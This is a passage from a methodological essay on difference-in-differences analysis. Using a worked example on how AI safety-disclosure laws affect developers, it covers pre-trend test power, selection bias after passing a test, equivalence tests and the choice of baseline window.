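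If the only possible violation of parallel trends were a linear difference, an analyst could skip the test and control for the trend, as Roth notes. In the running example, this means subtracting 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points, which gives an estimate of 9.8. But uncertainty about the slope then adds to the uncertainty of the estimate, widening the interval from ± 13.6 to ± 25.

### When the gap widens faster and faster

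A pre-trend test checks for violations of parallel trends before the rule, but the bias depends on violations after it. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) connects the two by assuming that if the earlier violations are below a level the analyst set in advance, the later ones are no more severe than the earlier ones. If this assumption is false, passing the test can be misleading even when the test is powerful. *Back to Feedback* (2025) cites a case in which a pre-trend test found no problem, but the difference-in-differences estimates were far from the results of an experiment.

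The test fails most clearly when the gap accelerates. Roth observes that a difference growing exponentially will be small before treatment, the period the test uses, and large afterwards. If the difference levels off instead, the test has a good chance of detecting a steep early trend that adds little bias later. The table compares three ways the gap in the running example could have widened without the rule, each of which would bias the estimate by the same 11 points.

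| Change in the gap from one half-year to the next | Total rise over the pre-period | Chance that the slope test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the previous change | 22.8 points | 55% |
| The same every time | 11.0 points | 18% |
| Double the previous change | 3.8 points | 6% |

In the last row, the test detects a difference in trends barely more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. The gap rises by less than 4 points over the whole pre-period, then by more than 4 in the first half-year after the rule and almost 9 in the next. On a plot, the rule would appear to have taken effect on schedule and become more effective as developers adjusted to it.

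Compound growth is the simplest reason to expect this shape among AI developers. Suppose that without any rule the covered developers report 20 safety tests each in the first half-year, the others report 10, and both numbers grow by 30% every half-year. The gap is then 10, 13, 17 and 22 in the four half-years before the rule, and 29 and 37 in the two after it. Difference-in-differences would estimate that the rule added about 17 tests per developer, although it added none. The two groups' trends would be exactly parallel in logarithms, which is a good reason to run the test on both the raw and log scales when the outcome is a count.

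Laws that apply above a revenue threshold may add to this, because they tend to cover companies that have recently grown fast. If a company's safety staff and number of releases grow with its revenue, the gap between its published output and that of smaller rivals could widen at an increasing rate. Public pressure might also rise with the abilities of a company's models and fall mostly on the few leading developers. Competition could instead lead the largest developers to cut back their disclosures at an increasing rate, which would make the estimate too low.

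These arguments are not based on measurements. The three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index are too few and too different from one another to show whether such gaps widen faster over time. Scoring out of 100 also limits how long that could continue, because the leading developers eventually run out of points to gain. The danger is greatest for outcomes with no upper limit, such as counts of tests or pages.

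### What to report

A study should state the smallest slope that its test had an 80% chance of detecting, and next to it the bias that this slope would cause. diff-diff's *Pre-Trends Power Analysis (Roth 2022)*, a tutorial for a statistical software package, uses the term "minimum detectable violation" for this quantity and recommends reporting power alongside every pre-trend test. For the running example, the report could read:

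- The fitted trend before the rule was 0.4 points per half-year, with a 95% interval from −6.6 to 7.4.
- The test had 80% power against a slope of 10.0, which would bias the estimate by 30 points. The estimate is 11.
- Against a slope of 3.7, enough to produce the whole estimate, the power was 18%.
- If the gap had widened by twice as much each half-year and produced the same bias, the power would have been 6%.

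The last line matters because the first three assume that the violation of parallel trends is linear. Both Roth's software and diff-diff accept other shapes, so an analyst can enter the violation that seems most likely for the developers being studied.

Roth and colleagues describe another option, "non-inferiority" tests, which put the burden of proof on the analyst. The null hypothesis is that the earlier trend was large, and the analyst has to show from the data that it was small, so a study with little data fails the test instead of passing it. In the running example, an analyst willing to accept 5 points of bias would have to rule out slopes beyond 1.7 in either direction, and no result could do that. Even an estimated slope of zero would pass only if the analyst accepted slopes up to 5.9, or about 18 points of bias. Passing such a test still doesn't guarantee that the confidence interval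 for the effect is valid.

de Chaisemartin (2026), in *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences*, proposes using the earlier changes in the gap as a yardstick instead of testing whether they are zero. The gap in the example changed by +15, −11 and +1 before the rule and by +10 when the rule began, so two of the three earlier changes were larger. The method allows a differential trend as long as the typical size of the changes stays stable, which rules out an accelerating gap. Like the comparison with earlier periods in the last section, it needs about ten years of half-yearly data to give a result at the 5% level.

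An analyst can calculate the smallest detectable slope before collecting any outcomes after the rule, since it depends only on the noise and the number of earlier periods. If a slope of that size would bias the estimate by more than any effect the rule could plausibly have, passing the test is almost no evidence for parallel trends. The analyst then has to argue for parallel trends from knowledge of the developers, such as why some came under the rule and others did not, and what else was changing at the time.

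## Using the estimate after the test has passed

If a pre-trend test misses a differential trend, the estimate remains biased, and using only estimates that pass the test can make the bias worse. When a trend exists, the data sets that pass are mostly those in which noise hid it, and the same noise can push the estimated effect further from the truth.

### How passing selects the data

Suppose the gap in the running example would have grown by 7.0 points per half-year without the rule, a trend that the slope test detects half the time. The fitted slope averages 7.0 over all the data sets that chance could produce, but only about 4.2 over those that pass the test. In a typical passing data set, chance makes the early gaps a little too high and the later ones a little too low, which flattens the fitted line.

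This matters most to an analyst who measures the effect from the last pre-period, t = 0. That baseline already gives a bias of 1.5 × 7.0 = 10.5 points, because the middle of the post-period is 1.5 half-years later. Among passing data sets, the gap at t = 0 is also 4.3 points too low on average, which raises the bias to about 14.8 points.

Roth derives a general formula for this:

E[β̂_post | pass] = τ_post + δ_post + Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹ × (E[β̂_pre | pass] − β_pre)

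- β̂_post is the estimated effect, and E[β̂_post | pass] is its average over the data sets that pass.
- τ_post is the true effect.
- δ_post is the bias from the differential trend before any testing.
- β̂_pre is the list of estimated coefficients before treatment, and β_pre is the list of their true values. The bracket is therefore the amount by which passing shifts their average.
- Σ₁₂ contains the covariances between the estimated effect and the earlier coefficients, and Σ₂₂ contains the variances and covariances of the earlier coefficients. Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹ works like a regression slope. It measures how far the estimated effect tends to move when noise moves the earlier coefficients.

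The slope test uses only one summary of the earlier coefficients, the fitted slope, so in the example the matrices reduce to single numbers. The covariance between the estimate and the fitted slope is −19.2, because a gap at t = 0 that is too high by chance makes the line steeper and the estimate smaller. The variance of the fitted slope is 12.8. Their ratio is −1.5, and the bias among passing data sets is

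10.5 + (−1.5) × (4.15 − 7.0) = 10.5 + 4.3 = 14.8

If trends are parallel, the last term is zero. A two-sided test rejects upward and downward slopes equally often, so passing it doesn't shift the average of the earlier coefficients, and the estimate stays unbiased.

### When passing makes the bias worse

In general, the extra term can raise or lower the bias. Roth proves that it always makes the bias worse if the gap would have kept moving in one direction and if the event-study coefficients are equally noisy, with the same positive correlation between every pair. His proof covers the common test that checks each earlier coefficient separately. The gap's path can be straight or curved, so the result includes the accelerating gaps that pre-trend tests are least likely to detect.

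The condition on the noise is plausible because event-study coefficients all subtract the gap in the same reference period and so share its noise. In the running example, each coefficient has a variance of 128 and each pair has a covariance of 64, which satisfies the condition. Real data will satisfy it only roughly. For the average effect, the extra bias had the same direction as the bias from the trend in 10 of the 12 published studies Roth examined. For a trend that the test would detect half the time, passing the test added as much as 48% to the bias in the average effect and as much as 103% to the bias in the first period's effect.

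The result doesn't apply to gaps that change direction. Roth's example is the temporary dip that researchers expect in job training studies. A developer that signs a pledge just after an unusually bad year would produce a similar pattern.

Roth also shows that restricting attention to data sets that pass never increases the variance of the estimate, provided any weighted average of two passing sets of coefficients would also pass. Most tests meet this condition. In the example, the estimate's standard deviation is 9.8 across all data sets. Among those that pass, it is 8.8 with a true slope of 7.0 and 9.4 with parallel trends. The usual 95% interval is therefore slightly wider than necessary when trends are parallel. In *Is Inference Conditional on Not Rejecting a Pre-test Less Reliable than Unconditional Inference?*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024) prove more generally that inference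 after passing remains valid, and is typically conservative, if the conditions the test checks are true and some mild technical conditions hold.

When trends differ, the smaller variance helps little because the interval is centred on the wrong value. In the example, the 95% interval misses the true effect in 19% of all data sets and in about 31% of those that pass the test. Roth's survey shows that the miss rate among data sets that pass can be higher or lower than the overall rate. With a difference in trends that the test would detect half the time, the rate rises from 49% to 75% for a 2017 study by Deryugina and falls from 49% to 28% for a 2014 study by Bosch and Campos-Vazquez.

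### A baseline that the test doesn't distort

The two-by-two estimate of 11 points uses the average of all four earlier gaps as its baseline. The slope test gives those gaps weights of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to zero, while the baseline weights them equally. Noise that tilts the line therefore tends neither to raise nor to lower the average:

covariance = 64 × (−1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/(5 × 4) = 0

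If the noise is normally distributed and independent across periods, the estimate and the test are then independent, so passing the test adds no distortion. But the trend still adds 3γ, or 21 points, to the estimate.

| Baseline | Bias, all data sets | Bias, passing data sets | 95% interval misses, all | 95% interval misses, passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pre-period only | 10.5 | 14.8 | 19% | 31% |
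| All four pre-periods | 21 | 21 | 86% | 86% |

An analyst who chose the four-period baseline to avoid distortion from selection would remove 4.3 points of it but add 10.5 points of bias from the trend. If the noise had an autocorrelation of 0.3, passing the test would reduce the 21 points by about 0.8.

### Screening studies before publication

Journals, and perhaps ministries commissioning evaluations, may want to see only studies that pass. In Roth's model, a share θ of studies have a differential trend and the rest have parallel trends. If every study is published, the average bias is θ times the bias from the trend. If only passing studies are published, fewer of them have a differential trend, because the test rejects some that do, but those that pass may be more biased on average than all studies with a trend. Roth concludes that screening can raise or lower the average bias.

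Applying his model to the running example shows how much depends on power. Suppose half of all studies have a trend and the rest do not:

| Trend in the biased half | Baseline | Average bias, all studies | Average bias, passing studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 (50% power) | Last pre-period | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| 7.0 (50% power) | All four | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| 3.7 (18% power) | Last pre-period | 2.8 | 3.3 |
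| 3.7 (18% power) | All four | 5.5 | 5.1 |

When the last pre-period is the baseline, screening barely changes the average under the larger trend. Under the smaller trend, it makes published studies more biased, because the test removes few of the bad studies and distorts the estimates from those that pass. With the four-period baseline, screening always reduces bias, but the published studies are still more biased than they would be with the last pre-period as the baseline.

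The same selection can happen within a single project. An analyst who tries several comparison groups and keeps the one whose earlier gaps look flattest is selecting on noise, and readers see only the group that passed the test.

### Whether to test at all

Ghose Chowdhury simulated studies in which the policy had no effect but the groups' trends differed by 0.10 standard deviations per period. A valid test of the policy's effect would give a significant result in 5% of the data sets. The actual rate was 71.7% overall and 24.9% among the data sets that passed the pre-trend test.

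The false-positive rate was about two thirds lower among studies that passed the test than among all studies, but a study that passed was still five times as likely to report a false effect as its stated error rate implied. Because of this remaining risk, Ghose Chowdhury recommends reporting the estimate whatever the test finds, together with a sensitivity analysis.

The two rates are reported without a sample size, and if they pool simulations of different sizes, they make the test look more useful than it is. Small samples pass more often, and they also produce fewer significant effects because their estimates are noisier. The false-positive rate would then be lower among passing data sets even if passing did not lower it at any given sample size.

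Abadie and colleagues make the case for testing. They accept Roth's point that a biased study that slips through may be especially misleading, but they judge that catching some of the bad studies is likely to be worth more. They work out when screening reduces average bias:

(1 − π)δ_s / [(1 − π)θ + (1 − α)(1 − θ)] < δ

Here π is the test's power, α is its false-alarm rate, θ is the share of studies with a trend, δ is the bias of those studies before screening, and δ_s is their bias after they pass the test. With perfect power, the left side is zero and screening always helps. With a trend of 7.0 in the running example and the last pre-period as the baseline, the condition holds only if fewer than about 55% of studies have a trend. With a trend of 3.7, it does not hold for any share.

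Their evidence is a simulation built on the American divorce data. They set the effect of the laws to zero and gave half the simulated studies a straight-line trend, just steep enough for the test to detect it half the time. Screening reduced the bias of the usual event-study estimates. They also tried an estimator by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess that is uncorrelated with the pre-trend test. Screening reduced its bias by more, but it mostly remained more biased than the screened event-study estimates, especially soon after treatment. As in the running example, this is because the estimator compares later outcomes with the average of the whole pre-period.

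Even with 48 states and 41 years of data, the main version of the test in that simulation raised a false alarm 15% of the time instead of 5%. A version that used resampling to keep false alarms at 5% detected the trend only 31% of the time.

In their real divorce data, the test was precise enough that an earlier coefficient as small as the effects found soon after reform would have been significant. The running example doesn't meet this standard, because an earlier coefficient in its invented data must exceed 22 points to be significant, while the estimated effects are 10 and 14 points.

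de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille add a qualification in favour of testing. They identify conditions under which confidence intervals contain the truth more often after passing than before, even when the tested conditions are false. So passing doesn't always make a biased study less reliable.

With three treated developers, there is a much stronger case for plotting the earlier gaps than for using them as a pass-fail test. A steep trend could still show up, and the earlier periods are readers' only direct evidence of whether the groups were already diverging. But the test has too little power to justify dropping the study if it fails or treating the estimate as sound if it passes. The analyst should fix the baseline in advance and report the same estimate either way.

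### Making the analyst prove that the trend was small

The non-inferiority tests from the last section, also called equivalence tests, require the analyst to show that the earlier trend was small. Roth and colleagues credit this approach to Bilinski and Hatfield and to Dette and Schumann.

Suppose the analyst in the running example will tolerate slopes of up to 2 points per half-year in either direction, which would bias the two-by-two estimate by up to 6 points. The analyst runs two tests, each at the 5% level, to see whether the data rule out slopes of +2 or more and whether they rule out slopes of −2 or less. Both tests succeed only if the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies entirely between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

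The fitted slope is 0.4 with a standard error of 3.58, so the interval runs from −5.5 to 6.3. An interval this wide cannot show that the true slope is within the tolerance, whatever the fitted slope. To pass the test 80% of the time when there is no trend, the study would need about 82 treated developers and 247 comparison developers over the same four half-years.

Failing an equivalence test doesn't show that a trend existed. In the example, the ordinary test gives no evidence of a trend, and the equivalence test gives no evidence that any trend was small. Reporting both results describes the data more accurately than reporting the ordinary test alone.

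The approach can change conclusions in studies with more data. In *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023), Dette and Schumann reanalysed a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky and concluded that its estimated effects might simply reflect differences in trend that traditional pre-tests could not detect. In simulations, their own tests had high power only in sufficiently large samples.

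An equivalence test also selects on noise. If the analyst in the running example tolerated slopes of up to 10, which is far too generous, and the true slope was 7.0, the data would pass about 21% of the time. Among those data sets, the bias measured from the last pre-period would average 17.8 points, more than after the ordinary test, because passing requires an even flatter line. This is one reason showing that the earlier trend was small does not make the usual confidence interval valid.

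### A wider interval for data that pass

Mikhaeil and Harshaw, in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, keep a preliminary test but change both the test and the interval that follows it. They start from the change in the gap between neighbouring periods that would have occurred without the rule. The size of these changes before treatment is

S_pre = (average of |change|^p)^(1/p)

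The analyst chooses p. With p = 1, the measure is the average absolute change. Larger values give more weight to the biggest changes, and p = ∞ gives the single largest one. S_post is the same measure after treatment, which nobody can observe.

The analyst also sets a threshold M before looking at the data. The central assumption, called conditional extrapolation, is that if S_pre is no larger than M, then S_post is no larger than S_pre. If S_pre exceeds M, S_post could be any size, and difference-in-differences is the wrong method. The analyst therefore needs a preliminary test of whether S_pre exceeds M. The ordinary parallel trends assumption doesn't require such a test, because it concerns only what would have happened after the rule.

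The procedure has two steps:

1. Estimate S_pre from the data. If the estimate is M or more, stop and report no effect.
2. Otherwise report the interval: estimate ± (κ × estimated S_pre + allowance for noise).

The factor κ reflects how changes accumulate, since a shift in the gap in the first half-year after the rule is still there in the second. With two periods after the rule, κ is 2 when p = 1 and 1.5 when p = ∞. The allowance for noise covers chance errors in the estimates of both the effect and S_pre.

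Their first example is a Vietnamese pilot programme that abolished elected district councils in ten provinces in 2009. The data cover 2006, 2008 and 2010, so the only change to examine from before the programme is the one between 2006 and 2008. They set M to half the overall level of each outcome.

| Outcome | Earlier change in the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Educational and cultural programmes | Close to zero, but imprecisely estimated | Passes; interval contains zero |
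| Tap water as main source of drinking water | Larger, but more precisely estimated | Passes; interval contains zero |
| Agricultural extension centre | Above the threshold | Fails; no interval reported |

For the first two outcomes, the new intervals are wider than the conventional ones. Mikhaeil and Harshaw take them as support for the view that abolishing the councils had little effect on those services. This reading is generous, because an interval that contains zero can also contain large effects. The method's main attraction is that it sometimes requires the analyst to stop the analysis, as it does for the third outcome.

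### Applying it to three treated developers

In the running example, the gap changed by +15, −11 and +1 before the rule. With p = 1, the estimated S_pre is (15 + 11 + 1)/3 = 9. The method used for Vietnam would set M at half the treated developers' earlier average of 40, which is 20, so the data would pass. In a second illustration, on gun laws in Virginia, Mikhaeil and Harshaw set M for p = 1 at a fifth of the average outcome. That would make M 8 here, and the data would fail.

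If the data pass, the interval is too wide to be useful. This method measures the estimate from t = 0, which gives 12 points. The allowance for a differential trend is 2 × 9 = 18 points, and adding the allowance for noise widens the interval to more than 60 points on either side.

The estimated S_pre of 9 is also no evidence that the trends differed. Each change in the gap has a noise standard deviation of 11.3, so noise would produce an average absolute change of 9.0 even if the trends were parallel. With so few treated developers, the method mostly measures noise, then widens the interval as if that noise were a difference in trends.

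Among data sets that pass, the 95% interval is guaranteed to contain the true effect at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, and only if the true S_pre is not too close to M. The sample has to grow because, with enough data, a study whose true S_pre is safely below M passes almost every time, so passing no longer selects the data sets in which noise helped the study pass.

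That argument doesn't apply with three treated developers, because a law that covers three companies doesn't cover more of them as the analyst collects data. Adding comparison developers can remove at most a quarter of the noise variance in the gap, and adding releases from the same companies cannot remove the noise that a company's releases share. The guarantee also assumes that the estimates are close to normally distributed and that the analyst can estimate their variances and covariances accurately, but three developers provide very little information about the treated group's contribution to those variances and covariances.

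Mikhaeil and Harshaw's examples don't fill the gap. Their simulation of how often the interval is right used 100 units per group in each period. For Virginia, they had only state averages and created artificial county data to illustrate the interval. Even the Vietnam study may have fewer independent units than its calculations assume, because the calculations allow for correlated noise only within districts, but the government chose whole provinces.

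An analyst who still wants to use the conditional method can check it by simulation before seeing the results. The simulation should use three treated developers, nine comparison developers and six half-years, with several plausible trends and levels of noise. The analyst can then use the share of simulated data sets passing the test in which the interval contains the true effect, instead of relying on a guarantee that applies only to large samples.

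## Choosing how many earlier periods to use

The estimate in the running example is 12 points if the baseline is the last half-year before the rule and 11 points if it is the average of all four half-years before the rule. An analyst could also average two or three half-years, or collect older scores and average eight. Each extra period makes the baseline less noisy but also moves it further back in time, so any difference in trend between the groups biases the estimate more.

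### Bias and variance by window length

Suppose the analyst uses the last L periods before the rule and the first m periods after it. The earlier periods run from t = −(L − 1) to 0, so their middle is at −(L − 1)/2. The later periods run from 1 to m, so their middle is at (m + 1)/2. The two middles are (L + m)/2 periods apart. If the gap would have kept changing by γ each period without the rule, then

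bias = γ(L + m)/2

If the noise in each gap is independent and has variance σ², then

variance = σ²(1/L + 1/m)

Squared bias plus variance is the mean squared error, which measures how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth. In the running example, σ² is 64 and m is 2.

| Earlier periods (L) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error, γ = 0.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5γ | 96.0 | 96.6 | 105.0 | **152.3** |
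| 2 | 2γ | 64.0 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 164.0 |
| 3 | 2.5γ | 53.3 | 54.9 | **78.3** | 209.6 |
| 4 | 3γ | 48.0 | 50.3 | 84.0 | 273.0 |
| 5 | 3.5γ | 44.8 | 47.9 | 93.8 | 351.1 |
| 6 | 4γ | 42.7 | 46.7 | 106.7 | 442.7 |
| 7 | 4.5γ | 41.1 | **46.2** | 122.1 | 547.4 |
| 8 | 5γ | 40.0 | 46.3 | 140.0 | 665.0 |

Adding a second earlier period lowers the variance by 32, but adding an eighth lowers it by only about 1. The variance can't fall below 32 however many earlier periods are used, because the two half-years after the rule contribute that much. Each added period also increases the squared bias by more than the one before.

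Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives a formula for the best window, before rounding to a whole number of periods:

L²(L + m) = 2σ²/γ²

Long windows therefore help most when the data are noisy. With ten times as many developers in each group, σ² would be 6.4, and the best window for a slope of 2 would be one half-year instead of three.

The formula depends on γ, which the analyst doesn't know. In the running example, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −6.6 to 7.4, so the data are compatible with all three slopes in the table. The best windows for those slopes are seven, three and one earlier periods, respectively.

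Using too many earlier periods can increase the error more than using too few. Using one period when the slope is 0.5 roughly doubles the mean squared error, from 46 to 97. Using seven when the slope is 5 more than triples it, from 152 to 547, or a typical error of 23 points. If an analyst thinks the three slopes are equally likely, using two periods gives the lowest average mean squared error, 103.

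Minimising the mean squared error doesn't make the confidence interval valid. With a slope of 2 and the best window of three periods, the bias is 5 points and the standard error is 7.3, so the usual 95% interval misses the true effect about 10% of the time.

### What a short window costs the pre-trend test

A short window also weakens the test for a trend. For the test to detect a slope 80% of the time, the slope must be at least 3.5 points per half-year with eight earlier periods, 10.0 with four and 15.8 with three. As in the earlier power calculation, these thresholds are 2.8 times the standard error of the fitted slope, which is σ/√[L(L² − 1)/12] for L earlier gaps.

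The analyst can use different windows for the test and the baseline. If the data go back eight half-years, the test can use all eight while the baseline uses the last two. A slope of 3.5 would then bias the estimate by 7 points, compared with 17 if the baseline also used all eight. The longer test window helps only if the trend was roughly steady throughout the four years, because an old trend that has since stopped is a poor guide to the bias now.

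### When older periods stop being informative

Using eight half-years of data from before California's SB 53 would mean starting in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Nearly every company would score zero for that period on a checklist about how it tests its AI agents, and xAI, founded in 2023, would have no score. The gap between the groups in 2022 would reflect different products and a different set of companies than in later periods. Such early periods add noise or bias that the formulas above leave out, so the analyst should exclude them even if the formulas favour a longer window.

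Old periods can also be useless for a purely statistical reason. Roth and colleagues give the example of an outcome that follows a random walk, in which each period's value is the previous one plus a new, permanent shock. Once the latest value is known, older values add nothing to a forecast. If the gap in the running example behaved this way and each shock had variance ω², an estimate measured from t = 0 would have a variance of 1.25ω². Averaging all four earlier gaps would raise it to 2.125ω², so a longer window would increase both bias and variance.

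The noise in AI disclosure probably lies somewhere between independent noise and a random walk, since a company that publishes a good template one year tends to keep it. *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (Chen, Sant'Anna and Xie, 2025) uses simulations of 400 firms over 11 years to compare common estimators with a new one, which weights each earlier period according to how its noise is related to the noise in other periods. With independent noise, equal weights were almost as accurate as the new estimator, while using only the last earlier period gave a typical error 61% larger than the new estimator's. With a random walk, the typical error was 18% larger with equal weights and only 8% larger with the last period alone.

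Their method has to estimate those weights from the data, which requires many units. In simulations with 50 units, the 95% intervals from its standard formula covered the true effect only 80% of the time, although resampling raised this to 94%. Three treated developers are too few to estimate how their noise is correlated over time, so the analyst has to choose the weights by judgement.

If the analyst drops the last half-year because of anticipation, the bias for any given L grows by γ.

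### Letting the data choose

Igarashi proposed a way to automate the choice in May 2026. For each candidate window, the analyst does the following:

1. Estimate the effect and square its standard error to get the variance.
2. Subtract the shortest-window estimate from this one and treat the difference as the bias.
3. Square the difference and add the variance.

The analyst then uses the window with the smallest total. In the running example, the estimate is 12 and the total is 96 with one earlier period, 12.5 and 64.3 with two, 9 and 62.3 with three, and 11 and 49 with four, so the analyst uses four.

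This procedure doesn't change the estimated effects in an ordinary event study. Each coefficient uses only its own period and t = 0, so the coefficients after the rule stay at 10 and 14 however many older periods the analyst adds. Igarashi therefore removes the separate coefficients for earlier periods, which makes the average of the whole window the baseline. That version can't test for a pre-trend, so Igarashi reserves it for data that have already passed the ordinary test. With three treated developers, passing that test is only weak evidence that there was no pre-trend.

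The idea comes from regression discontinuity, which compares units just above and just below a threshold, such as firms on either side of a revenue limit. The analyst must decide how far from the threshold to look. A wider band includes more units, but they are less comparable, just as a longer pre-period includes more data, but some of it is older. Imbens and Kalyanaraman (2009), in *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for the Regression Discontinuity Estimator*, choose the band that minimises an approximation to the mean squared error.

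Igarashi illustrates the rule with a simulated data set of 50 units per group and a true effect of 100. The rule selects a window of "length 3", meaning four earlier periods, which gives an estimate of 95.4 with a standard error of 6.1. Using all ten earlier periods gives 91.6 with a standard error of 4.6.

In this design, the comparison group's outcome rises by 11 each period before treatment, and the treated group's rises by 10. From then on, both rise by 10, apart from the treatment effect. The gap (treated minus comparison) is therefore 1 point too large in the last earlier period, 2 points too large in the one before, and so on. Averaging the last four earlier periods gives a bias of −2.5, and averaging all ten gives −5.5.

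Igarashi's theoretical formula for the bias is γℓ/(ℓ + ℓ_post), where γ is the slope of the trend, ℓ is the length of the window and ℓ_post is the number of later periods. With a slope of 1 and the simulation's 11 later periods, the formula gives a bias of only about 0.2 for length 3 and 0.45 for the full window. It gives zero for the shortest window, whose actual bias is −1. The formula also doesn't fit a trend that continues after treatment, because four earlier and 11 later periods would then produce a bias of 7.5.

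The rule still chose well in this data set. The reported standard errors imply that each unit's noise has a standard deviation of about 50. The true mean squared error is then 40 with four earlier periods, 49 with all ten and 110 with one. The lowest possible error is 38, with six periods. In a second simulation, the effect grows over time and the true value of the targeted coefficient is 30. The rule picks seven earlier periods, and the resulting estimate is 50.9, with a standard error of 22.

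Igarashi also applies the method to an early-retirement programme for Illinois teachers and its effect on mathematics scores, where the choice of window hardly matters. The estimated effect on standardised scores in 1997, per experienced teacher, is 0.0098 with the shortest window and 0.0109 with the longest, which the rule selects. The total that the rule minimises is only 2% lower for the longest window than for the shortest.

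### Why the rule confuses noise with bias

Two estimates from the same data differ partly by chance, and squaring the difference turns that chance variation into apparent bias. If the noise is independent, the difference between the L-period estimate and the one-period estimate has variance σ²(1 − 1/L). Adding the variance of the L-period estimate gives

σ²(1 − 1/L) + σ²(1/L + 1/m) = σ²(1 + 1/m)

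The right-hand side is the variance of the one-period estimate. A longer window therefore lowers the variance term by exactly as much as it raises the noise in the bias term. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) use the general version of this result in *Adapting to Misspecification*. If an estimate is the most precise possible under its assumptions, the variance of the difference between it and a less precise estimate equals the difference between their variances.

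A trend adds the difference between the two windows' biases, which is γ(L − 1)/2. The average total in Igarashi's rule is therefore

γ²(L − 1)²/4 + σ²(1 + 1/m)

The second part is the same for every window. In the running example it is 96, even though using four periods instead of one halves the variance. If there is any trend, the average total is lowest for the shortest window, so only noise can make the rule pick a longer one.

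Noise often makes it do so, because squared noise is usually below its average and occasionally far above it. Suppose the analyst in the running example uses the rule to choose between one period and four. The rule selects four if the two estimates differ by less than 6.9 points. This happens 68% of the time with parallel trends, 64% with a slope of 2 and 45% with a slope of 5, so the rule responds only weakly to the trend it is supposed to detect.

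In Igarashi's first simulation, the rule probably also chose four periods because the estimates happened to lie close together. The reported squared bias for the chosen window is 23.5, but noise alone would produce 75 on average.

Statisticians who work on density estimation, which turns scattered data points into a smooth curve, have met this problem before and corrected it. Varet, Lacour and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical performance of Penalized Comparison to Overfitting for multivariate kernel density estimation*, judge each curve by its squared distance from the least smoothed one. They note that this distance overstates the bias, and they subtract the part that noise contributes. For the choice of window, the corrected total is

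(difference between the estimates)² − σ²(1 − 1/L) + σ²(1/L + 1/m)

Varet and colleagues multiply their variance term by a constant λ. The theory and their simulations favour λ = 1, while values below 0 make the error increase sharply. With independent noise, Igarashi's rule picks the same window as the corrected rule with λ = 0, so it is exactly at that boundary. Lacour, Massart and Rivoirard (2016), in *Estimator selection*, describe how a rule of this kind can systematically prefer the most flexible model when it penalises noise too little, and have an error close to that of the worst candidate.

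Even with the correction, the method is unreliable for three treated developers. In the running example, the correction estimates the squared bias of the four-period window as 1 − 48 = −47, which is impossible. It also measures bias only relative to the shortest window, which itself has a bias of 1.5γ. The table shows the mean squared error when the choice is between one period and four.

| True slope | Always one | Always four | Igarashi's rule | Corrected rule |
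|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 48 | 86 | 75 |
| 2 | 105 | 84 | 102 | 99 |
| 5 | 152 | 273 | 173 | 198 |

Neither rule does as well as the better fixed choice at any of the three slopes. The corrected rule does better than the other rule when the trend is small and worse when it is large, because it picks four periods more often.

Imbens and Kalyanaraman add a term that grows with the uncertainty about the bias, because their method could otherwise produce far too wide a band when the estimated bias happens to be near zero. A similar term in the window rule would lead to shorter windows when the bias estimate is very noisy.

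Armstrong and colleagues combine the two estimates instead of picking one. In one of their examples, a precise but possibly biased method gives an estimate that an extra newspaper raises voter turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. A more robust method gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. The difference between the two is not significant in a conventional test, so a researcher who relied on that test would report 0.26. Their simplest procedure moves the robust estimate towards the precise one by 0.64 times the standard error of the difference, which gives about 0.36.

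They compare both procedures with an ideal one that knows the size of the bias. In the worst case, the conventional test's mean squared error is 118% above that of the ideal procedure, while theirs is 46% above it. But this guarantee assumes that the robust estimate is unbiased, and in the running example even the one-period estimate is biased if the trend continues.

### Subtracting the trend with double difference-in-differences

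Earlier periods can also help the analyst remove a trend. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2021) lists three uses for these periods: checking for a trend, making the baseline more precise and correcting for a trend. In its review of two leading political science journals, only 20% of the papers that used difference-in-differences did all three.

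The correction replaces parallel trends with a weaker assumption, which they call parallel trends-in-trends. With two earlier periods, it says that without the rule the gap would have changed by as much in the next period as it did in the last one. The analyst subtracts that last change from the ordinary estimate. For the first half-year after the rule in the running example, this gives

(19 − 9) − (9 − 8) = 9

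Egami and Yamauchi call this sequential difference-in-differences. It removes a straight-line trend completely, but it raises the standard error from 11.3 to 19.6. It has a lower mean squared error than the ordinary estimate only if the trend's slope exceeds 16 points per half-year.

Their own method, double difference-in-differences, first tests whether the gap was changing before the rule. If the test finds no problem, the analyst takes a weighted average of the ordinary and sequential estimates, with weights that minimise the variance. In the example, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5:

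1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 10.5

This is the same as measuring from the average of the last two gaps, since 19 − 8.5 = 10.5. The match is exact when noise is independent, and when it isn't, the method can be more precise than a simple average. If the test finds a changing gap, the analyst uses the sequential estimate alone. If the weaker assumption is also implausible, Egami and Yamauchi say no credible estimate exists without stronger assumptions.

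Like any pre-trend test, the first step can miss a real slope. With two earlier periods in the running example, it would detect a slope 80% of the time only if the slope was about 32 points per half-year or steeper. Egami and Yamauchi recommend adding an equivalence test, but data from three treated developers can't pass a useful one.

A more general version uses K earlier periods and allows the gap to follow a polynomial of degree K − 1. It can handle an accelerating gap, but the estimates become very noisy. With all four earlier periods in the example, the estimate for the first half-year after the rule is −41, with a standard error of 67.

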